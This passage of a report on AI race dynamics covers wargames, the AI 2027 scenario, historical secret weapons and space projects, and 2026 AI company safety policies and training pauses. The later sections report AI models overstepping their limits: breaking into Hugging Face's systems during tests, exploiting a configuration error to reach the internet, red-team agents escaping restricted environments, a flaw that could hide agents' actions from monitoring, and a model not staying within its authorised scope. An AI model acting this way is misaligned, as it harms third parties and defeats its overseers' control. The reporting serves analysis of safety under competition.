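Company players spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but then put most of their research into capability and rushed to add safety at the end. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

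This is the most striking result in the paper, partly because many of the players already worried about AI risk. It also doesn't depend on the facilitators remembering how often something happened, since a single exception would have disproved it. But the situation was artificial. Teams often reached this point on the last turn, when waiting would have left them no later chance to win, whereas a real company would still exist after delaying a release by six months.

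In some games, teams paused before they reached the most advanced AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that this often prevented disaster. Stopping early may be easier than giving up the technology once it is within reach, though the games weren't set up to compare the two.

### How much the facilitators shaped the results

The three people who ran the games also helped design them, and they wrote the paper with a fourth researcher. They were supposed to fill in a form after each game, but did so for only 17 of the 43. On the form, they rated how strongly each of eleven themes, including agreements, espionage and military threats, had featured in the game, but the paper doesn't report these ratings. For the paper, each of the three reread the forms from their own games and listed what stood out. The fourth researcher then led a session in which they grouped their answers on virtual sticky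 notes.

Some of the findings also follow from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. They made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, partly to make players take rapid progress seriously. The slow response of governments in the game is therefore weak evidence that real governments would respond slowly.

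The games also cannot show how Chinese leaders would behave. Players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, but most of them came from Europe or the United States, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles. Their choices reflect what informed Westerners expect of China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and would like other teams to run similar games elsewhere.

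The games are more useful for finding moves that a simple model leaves out, though they can't show how likely any outcome is. A government considering a merged national project could use them to explore what a frightened rival might do next, or who would decide about deployment if the state supplied protection and a company kept the technology.

### A scenario written in advance

In a written scenario, the same people make every side's decisions. For *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the AI Futures Project started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. The group said it aimed to predict accurately and was not recommending either course.

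In *AI 2027*, China's leaders know by 2026 that they are behind in the AI race, largely because they lack computing power. They therefore send all new AI chips, whether made in the country or smuggled in, to one huge site, the Centralized Development Zone. It holds about 10% of the world's computing power for AI, roughly as much as a single leading American company. In this scenario, pooling keeps a country with few chips in the race. The formal models treat this case, in which laggards combine and close the gap, as dangerous.

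The reasoning is plausible, but the scenario can't be evidence for it, because its writers chose both the cause and the effect. Real events can partly test the reasoning. China's leading developers are still separate in late 2026, so the country has not centralised as early or as completely as in the scenario. That doesn't rule out the mechanism, since a government might respond in the same way to a larger gap or a bigger scare.

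The AI Futures Project has since written a second scenario, Plan A, which proposes a way out of the race rather than predicting its course. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote parts of Plan A, describes the new scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In it, the American government realises in the late 2020s that it can't control the situation while the race continues, and the plan depends on regulating AI jointly with China. Alexander invites critics to compare it with other plans and to demand better ones. A worked scenario makes this easier because a plan's supporters have to specify who does what and in which order. But writing one can't establish whether Washington and Beijing would agree to their parts.

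## Historical projects built in secret under rivalry

The people who built the first atomic bombs, the Soviet biological weapons and the first spacecraft meant for the Moon had real rivals, unlike players in a simulation game, and some of them died doing the work. We can compare their projects by what the builders believed about their rival, what they pooled, what they kept secret, what happened to safety, and what they did if the rival proved weaker than they had feared.

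### The fear of a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best documented case. In December 1938 the chemist Otto Hahn discovered in Berlin that uranium atoms could be split, a process called fission. By the end of April 1939 the German war office had a secret project to exploit it.

Physicists who had fled from Hitler to Britain and America feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, whose memorandum started the British programme in 1940, argued that no shelter could protect people from such a bomb and that the best defence was to have one too. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, considers the fear reasonable even in hindsight. Germany had started early and had the industrial capacity, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. But it lacked scientists,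 because Nazi persecution had driven many of the best abroad. Germany stopped trying to build a bomb in 1942.

The Allies didn't know this. Ord finds it puzzling that they spied so little on the German programme even though they worked hard to sabotage its supplies.

Scientists on the American project did not know how far Germany had progressed. In late 1942, after the first American reactor had sustained a chain reaction, they worried that Germany might have had a working reactor for years and could have stored enough radioactive material to poison Allied food supplies. By mid-1943, some of them had begun theoretical work on a poison of their own and identified the isotopes the body would absorb most readily. They dropped the idea when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack.

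Here the danger came from knowing too little about a rival, whereas Armstrong and colleagues warned about knowing too much. But Ord doesn't think better information would always have helped. News of the German programme before 1942 would probably have made the Americans hurry, and if Germany had known in 1942 how well the Americans were doing, it would very likely have expanded its own work. One reason, which the formal models leave out, is that a rival's progress is also evidence that the technology can be built. Governments hesitated to spend heavily on a bomb that might be impossible. The Soviet Union expanded its programme when it learned that others were working on a bomb, and again after Hiroshima.

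### What Britain and America pooled

For three years the American programme was little more than a committee, and it spent only $15 million. The British were ahead on theory. In July 1941 their MAUD report set out how to make a bomb from uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that best sustains an explosive chain reaction. The head of the American committee filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied.

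His visit helped persuade Washington to commit itself. In the three years from September 1942, under General Leslie Groves, the programme spent over a hundred times as much as it had in the previous three. By the end of the war it had cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 money, which was equal to nine days of American war spending. At its peak, in June 1944, it employed about 125,000 people. Conditions were bad and many left, so around half a million people worked on it at some point. Most of the effort went into building and running factories. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, received 4% of the money.

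The British report estimated that a uranium plant would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times that.

The Manhattan Project's large budget meant that it seldom had to choose between methods. It worked on a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb at the same time, and tried several ways of separating uranium. The two very different bombs were ready within days of each other. German scientists, by contrast, wrongly measured how well graphite would work in a reactor and never checked the result, so Germany depended on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies attacked repeatedly.

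In 1943 British scientists joined the Americans at Los Alamos. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without British help. Groves called it "helpful but not vital", but also wrote that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima. Either way, pooling made the project faster. It also brought in Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group who was spying for the Soviet Union.

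### Keeping secrets from the staff

Groves compartmentalised the project, telling people only what they needed to know for their own jobs. At Los Alamos the director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on freer discussion among the scientists. Elsewhere most workers didn't know they were helping to build a bomb.

The physicist Richard Feynman described in his talk *Los Alamos from Below* how secrecy created a danger at Oak Ridge, the site in Tennessee that separated uranium. The army had told the staff little about the material they were handling. Emilio Segrè, a visiting physicist from Los Alamos, found that they planned to store purified uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount of uranium is dangerous in water. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain, and told him to say, if the army objected, that Los Alamos could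 not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how the process worked. The army gave way and the plant changed its plans.

Secrecy also limited who could think about the bomb's consequences. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, told the atomic scientists not to discuss policy, because President Roosevelt wanted to leave that to a small political committee. Ord considers this a big mistake, because the politicians spent little time on policy and the scientists had many of the best ideas about it.

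Secrecy probably did hold back Germany. Leo Szilard persuaded fellow physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish his results on graphite, which might have shown the Germans their error about the material. But secrecy also revealed that there was something to hide. In 1940, Soviet scientists noticed that well-known American physicists had stopped publishing and guessed why.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

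In the summer of 1942, a group led by Oppenheimer discussed whether a fission bomb could set off a second, larger explosion by fusing light atoms. Edward Teller pointed out that either explosion would create temperatures never before known on Earth. The heat might also fuse atoms in the air or sea, and if the fusion spread, it would burn the whole planet.

Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's recollection that it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk.

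When nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release energy that heats the surrounding air, but hot air also loses energy as its electrons give off radiation that escapes. The fire can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. New calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that the losses would be larger, and that his first result had come from very pessimistic assumptions.

Emil Konopinski studied the question further at Los Alamos, and in 1946 he and two colleagues set out the argument in a report. Even though they deliberately exaggerated how easily nitrogen reacts, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Losses came closest to gains at temperatures far beyond the reach of any bomb then planned, where they were still about 1.6 times as large. The three nevertheless recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

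It is harder to say how sure the scientists were before the first test, in July 1945. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would destroy the world, which suggests that he didn't expect it to. The writer Pearl Buck later interviewed Compton and reported him as saying that he would have stopped the project if the risk had been above three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* casts doubt on this figure, because the 1946 report gives physical reasons why the fire would not spread and a calculation of that kind could not produce such a probability, though Compton seems never to have corrected it.

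The physics was right, but Ord criticises the way the scientists checked it. Nobody outside the project could review the work, and the people who did it wanted their country to have the bomb. He compares it with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when Los Alamos expected an explosion of 5 megatons and got 15. Its scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing, even though they had spent longer on the Bravo calculation and knew more about fusion by then. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 1946 report used worst-case assumptions and the Bravo forecast was a best estimate. Still, it shows that expert teams working in secret can be badly wrong about a new weapon.

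Ord suggests two checks that would have been possible even in wartime. One group could have had the job of making the strongest case against going ahead, and a separate group could have studied the problem from scratch.

Scientists took a possible catastrophe seriously even in such an urgent race, which is some reason for hope. But the check was quick and supported carrying on, so it doesn't show what they would have done if safety had required a year's delay. Stopping unilaterally would not have removed the danger, because if Teller had been right, a German test could have caused the same disaster.

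### Two deaths after the war

The Manhattan Project's best-known accidents happened after the race was over. On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night at Los Alamos. He was stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium to see how close it came to a chain reaction. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the plutonium. He dropped a brick onto the stack, which set off a burst of radiation, and he died less than a month later.

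In May 1946 Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same ball of plutonium. He was lowering a metal shell over it, using a screwdriver to keep the shell from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos then stopped doing such experiments by hand and moved the operators to a safe distance, according to the laboratory's own history, *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000).

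No rival was forcing either man to hurry. They may have kept habits they learned during the war, or they may have grown used to the danger, which also happens in projects without rivals. The remote equipment introduced afterward could have protected them, so their deaths are better evidence of poor precautions than of harm the race made unavoidable.

### After the German threat had gone

By the end of 1944, the Allies had learned that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British, had joined the project only to deter Hitler. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he resigned as soon as he heard that the Germans had given up long before. Holdren wrote in *Retrospective*, an obituary in Science, that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

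Security officers had a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a Soviet spy. The Manhattan Project let him leave but forbade him to tell his colleagues why, according to *Rotblat* (2009), a blog post that quotes his account. Secrecy kept them from hearing his reasons, though they might have stayed anyway.

The project had acquired other purposes. The war with Japan continued, and many officials expected an invasion to kill far more people than the bombs would. Some hoped to end the war before the Soviet Union could claim a share in the occupation of Japan, and to bargain over Europe from a stronger position. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and wanted to know before they negotiated whether the bomb worked. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

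In his 1985 article *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat wrote that the scientists' most common reason for staying on the project was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. In July 1945, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb before giving Japan a chance to surrender on clear terms. Byrnes opposed the petition, and it never reached the president. Groves later fired many of the signers.

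Continuing may have been rational, since the country was still at war. But the original reason for the project was gone, and the money, factories and staff already in place helped to keep it going. Anyone who defends a pooled AI project as a response to one rival would have to explain what would make it stop if that rival fell behind.

### The Soviet bomb and the river at Mayak

Soviet leaders had better information about their rival than the Americans had about Germany. In September 1941 a spy in London sent them a summary of the MAUD report, at about the time American scientists first saw its contents. In 1943 other spies told them that reactors could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium suitable for a bomb, neither of which Soviet scientists had worked out. Fuchs later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. One Soviet estimate put the stolen papers at 10,000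 typed pages. Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet project one or two years.

Soviet scientists also read what the United States published. The first edition of an official American report, in August 1945, contained a sentence about a problem that can stop a reactor's chain reaction. Censors removed the sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

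The spying also made some Western secrecy pointless. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to prevent an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill refused. Ord thinks the plan might not have prevented the Cold War but would have given away little, since the Soviets already had much of the information.

Stalin saw the American bomb as a threat, and after Hiroshima he put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of catching up. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) recounts that Beria insisted on copying the American design for the first Soviet bomb because it was known to work. The Soviet Union tested that bomb in August 1949.

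The plutonium came from Mayak, a closed site in the Urals. The plant had little capacity to store its radioactive waste, so from 1949 it poured much of the waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers downstream drank from and fished in. The authorities did not tell them why the water was dangerous. They moved about 7,500 people away, mostly years after the worst contamination. Researchers who later followed nearly 30,000 people from the riverside villages found higher death rates from cancer among those who had received higher doses of radiation. In September 1957 a tank of waste at Mayak exploded, which forced more than 10,000 other people to move. The Soviet government did not admit to the explosion until 1989.

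Haste to match the United States explains part of this. But the plant released most of the waste into the river in 1950 and 1951, after the first Soviet test had ended the American monopoly. By then the two countries were racing to build larger stockpiles. The United States, a democracy, did similar harm. Its plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, released large amounts of radioactive iodine in the 1940s, and the government published the records only in 1986. In both countries, the people who bore the risk could not object because they didn't know about it.

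### An outbreak in Sverdlovsk

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty that banned them but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme behind a network of civilian institutes. Ken Alibek, who became one of the programme's leaders, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too, when in fact the United States had left the race.

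In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, an explanation the American biologist Matthew Meselson found plausible when Soviet doctors presented it in 1988. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and a team of Russian and American researchers went to the city and worked out where the victims had been. Their paper *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported at least 66 deaths. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and farm animals had died farther along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on only one day at the start of April, so the laboratory must have released the spores into the air.

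According to Alibek, who heard this from others, workers removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. Whatever the exact cause, an ordinary mistake killed dozens of people, and the state could not investigate it openly without revealing that it was breaking the treaty. Officials took away the victims' medical records, but two local pathologists secretly kept tissue samples. The programme continued and moved anthrax production to Kazakhstan.

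This is the clearest example of secrecy hiding a failure. It is less informative about racing, because the Soviet Union had no real competitor and might have concealed the accident anyway.

### Two spacecraft in 1967

During the space race, the United States worked largely in public and the Soviet Union largely in secret, and both lost crews within three months of each other. President Kennedy had promised to land a man on the Moon before the end of the 1960s. On 27 January 1967, three astronauts were rehearsing a launch in the first crewed Apollo spacecraft. NASA, the American space agency, had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely. A fire started, probably from an electrical fault, and the men could not open the hatch in time. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket beneath the spacecraft held no fuel.

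The Soviet programme was under pressure to fly as well, because it had launched no cosmonauts for two years. None of the three uncrewed flights of its new Soyuz spacecraft had gone as planned, but the programme still launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1 on 23 April. A solar panel failed to open. The next day the main parachute failed, and Komarov died when the capsule hit the ground. Asif Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), a history based on Russian sources, describes the earlier failures and the political pressure to go ahead.

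Openness helped expose the program's failings after the Apollo fire, though it had not prevented it. NASA's review board published its criticisms of the design and workmanship within about ten weeks, and Congress held hearings. The hearings also revealed a harsh 1965 internal review of the main contractor, which NASA had not shown to Congress. The Soviet government announced Komarov's death and blamed the parachute, but did not disclose the wider problems. Both countries nevertheless stopped to fix their spacecraft. The next American crew flew 21 months after the fire, and the next Soviet crew flew 18 months after Komarov's death.

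Soviet secrecy may also have kept a warning from the Americans. In 1961 a Soviet trainee, Valentin Bondarenko, died in a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, and the Soviet Union concealed the accident until 1986. Knowing about the fire might have led NASA to reconsider using pure oxygen, but it might also have made no difference, because NASA already knew of similar fires in American test chambers.

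Unlike the bomb project, Apollo shrank after the United States won the race to the Moon. NASA landed astronauts there in July 1969, cancelled the last planned landings in 1970 and flew the final mission in 1972. Everyone had agreed in advance what winning meant, and the Moon had few other uses that would justify the cost of more flights.

### How well the nuclear comparison fits

Officials and company heads often compare AI with the atomic bomb, and the comparison has drawn many objections. Ord himself points out that the world is not in a total war, that AI is not only a weapon, and that companies and universities may matter more than national programmes.

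In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article in War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) compares who controls nuclear weapons with who controls advanced AI. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters elected the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order. The heads of AI companies also make decisions that could harm millions of people, but they answer mainly to investors. Governments keep nuclear weapons under guard, while AI companies make money by distributing their models as widely and quickly as they can. Gibbons concludes that advanced AI looks much harder to control than nuclear warheads.

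AI also has far more uses than nuclear technology. An article in the American journal Foreign Affairs, summarised in Russian in Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, adds that inspectors can track nuclear material much more easily than the components of an AI system. It also argues that people tend to overestimate how well nuclear controls have worked.

Another difficulty is that an AI race has no agreed finish line, and in this respect it looks worse than the race for the bomb. A test shows whether a bomb works, and Rotblat could leave when he learned that Germany didn't have one. A rival AI company that is a few months behind still has a working product and may catch up. It may never become clear that the rival has failed, so the people running a project meant to beat it could find reasons to continue indefinitely.

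The lesson about mistaken fears applies only partly to AI. AI companies can test each other's products, so they know far more about their competitors than the Allies knew about German physicists in 1942. Rival classified projects would lose much of this advantage.

Ord thinks that even a group with security as good as that of Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to spies within about two months to two years, so a project can't plan to build powerful AI first and then use its lead to make it safe. Despite having spies at Los Alamos, the Soviet Union needed four years to match the American bomb, because it had to build its own reactors and find its own uranium. An AI project might have less protection, because a rival that steals a finished model needs only enough chips to run it. But the rival would need skilled staff and many more chips to develop the next model, so a pooled project might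 still keep part of its lead.

Of the lessons from these projects, the one about checking for dangers depends least on the technology. The ignition calculation, the uranium at Oak Ridge and the anthrax outbreak were physically very different, but in each case secrecy kept information from people who could have spotted a danger or were exposed to it. A secret AI project could have the same problem, whoever owned it, unless it gave some outsiders access and let its own staff share what they found.

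### What a handful of cases can show

These projects are famous because they changed history or ended in disaster, so they are a poor sample of all projects with rivals. Secrecy adds another bias, since historians can study only the accidents that came to light.

We also cannot observe how the same projects would have gone without a rival. Ord calls the atomic bomb a kind of natural experiment because five powers attempted it, but all five were at war, and they differed in wealth, talent and much else. Deadlines can also be dangerous without a race. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The official inquiry partly blamed pressure to keep to an ambitious flight schedule, although no rival was about to overtake NASA.

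More cases would help, and Ord suggests wartime radar, the codebreakers at Bletchley Park and the sequencing of the human genome. Genome sequencing may be the closest to AI in one respect, because a publicly funded project raced against a private company. But a mistake there would have killed far fewer people than one with plutonium or anthrax, so the case could be more informative about speed and sharing than about safety.

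## The record of AI companies: safety work under competition

If a close race reduces safety effort, we would expect AI companies to test less, or promise less on safety, as their rivals get closer. There is some evidence of both. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or postponed work on their best models while the race went on, which conflicts with a simple reading of that prediction.

Outsiders rarely see a company's safety effort directly, so most of the evidence is indirect, such as the length of tests, the wording of policies and the timing of pauses.

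### Less time for testing

In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI had closer competitors by 2025, so the timing fits the prediction.

A shorter test isn't always worse, though, because an automated one may find in an hour what once took a team a week. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month, offers a different explanation. OpenAI could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests to keep up and still had experts examine models in more depth.

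Competition could still be the underlying cause, since rivalry is one reason to release models more often. Faster tests may also miss more. OpenAI treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw those abilities out. Testers with less time are less likely to find those methods before others do. To tell whether care had fallen, we would have to compare the dangers testers caught before release with those users discovered afterwards, for both GPT-4 and later models.

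Anthropic's experience shows why the amount of testing is a poor measure of care. In October 2024 the company extended the maximum interval between its full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter cycle had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, logs the change.

Rapid AI development can also weaken safety work even when companies don't cut back on it. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to learn more about the biological risks from its models, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

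### Promises that depend on rivals

Safety policies are public, so their wording is easier to check than the quality of tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models that reach a "High" level of dangerous capability, and also during development for models that reach the higher "Critical" level.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

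Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival that releases a dangerous model at 3. The last condition lets OpenAI drop to anything above 3, and a third company with the same clause could do the same. Neither could go below the rival, so the clause can't start a slide to zero, but it does let the least careful company set the lower limit for everyone else.

The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent harm from such a drop. It makes most sense for misuse, because withholding help from criminals achieves little if they can already get it from a rival's model. It makes less sense for a model that might do damage on its own, since a second such model adds another possible source of accidents. OpenAI would itself judge whether the condition was met, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

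Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competitive pressure and wanted room to respond, but it doesn't show that OpenAI used that room. When OpenAI described its safeguards in August 2026, it was tightening them and didn't invoke the clause.

Anthropic made a larger change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had measures to keep the risk acceptable. The original 2023 version, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, and neither promise depended on what rivals did.

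Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if a careful company paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

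An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay for the sake of these stricter measures. It covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its significant lead |
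| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close rival that is careless, which is the most worrying case in the race models. Against such a rival, Anthropic promises only the measures it has planned for itself. The pattern in the table resembles the result of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes more care when it is further ahead, except that Anthropic's own plans set a minimum level of care. The second row is a form of conditional restraint, but a single careless competitor would be enough to end it.

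Anthropic had other reasons for the change besides competition. It found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for joint action, and it blamed slow progress in government. Some of the strictest measures may also have been impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Even without a rival, a company that kept Anthropic's old promise might have had to stop for years.

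In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. He considers the Wall Street Journal's explanation, competitive pressure, oversimplified but not wrong. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still includes the appendix on competitors.

The same policy also provides evidence that safety practices can spread between companies. Within months of its first publication in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging this. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse into effect without waiting for others, at what it called a reasonable cost. That month it also narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated attempts by its own staff to steal the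 model. Anthropic argued that the chemical and biological risks came mainly from people using a model without safeguards, not from theft.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause in 2026 followed a July incident in which several of its models, during internal testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals to help with hacking. On 7 August, it found it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

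OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

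OpenAI continued other work, running smaller training runs and evaluations to check how its models behaved. It let research projects resume as each met new security rules, giving priority to safety work. The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It did report that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them.

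After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These halts covered only part of its testing and training.

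The two companies were therefore cautious at about the same time. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake. He noted that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement.

OpenAI's second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments to find weak points. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

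Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, in the middle of OpenAI's pause. Anthropic had presumably finished most of the work on the model earlier, so the launch shows only that it didn't delay a product to join the pause.

Outsiders could check little of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which both evaluate AI safety, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

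In September OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. But by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The decision therefore left OpenAI without a new flagship for two months at most, and it isn't clear how the successor would have done on the tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1.

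### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards before training a model of that size, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it was unhappy with its progress on security by January. He said no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

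Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving over a hundred more. Of the figures from 2026, these come closest to measuring safety effort as defined in the race models. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged they would make up for some of the lost time.

Rivals did not immediately match the delay. A few hours after the announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Those limits would apply at a later stage of development and didn't require OpenAI to stop anything that week.

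### How far the pauses count against the prediction

A company that cared only about being first would presumably have fixed the worst flaws and kept training. The pauses are therefore evidence against the simplest version of the prediction, that any close rival reduces a company's safety effort to zero.

OpenAI's two training pauses are weaker evidence against the formal models, in which a leader can use part of its lead for safety. The pauses add up to 25 days, so a company that was two months ahead could have taken both and still been ahead. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's work also hold back once the hazard is high enough, and a break-in by a company's own AI models is a good reason for it to raise its estimate of the hazard.

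All but the last of these decisions also followed an incident or a worrying test result. A company facing lawsuits, angry governments and a possible second break-in has reasons to stop that have little to do with its rivals. Anthropic's November delay is the best example of restraint without such a trigger, but it came after months of incidents across the industry and 11 days after the company's shares began trading. Amodei may have been thinking about investors and regulators as well as the model.

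No one can say what the companies would have done without competitors. OpenAI might have stopped for three months instead of two weeks. Or it might have felt no need to stop, because it would have been developing more slowly and might have avoided the break-in. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had other developers in mind during the August pause. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes him on the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", which is a reason both to take care and to hurry.

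### What the company heads say about the pressure

In September, before the November delay, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, the one step a company can take alone without falling behind.

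Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less supportive, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointing out that Meta had voluntarily delayed a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported that month. Hassabis had already proposed a standards body in July that would test frontier models from every company, and Siegler writes that other AI leaders endorsed the proposal.

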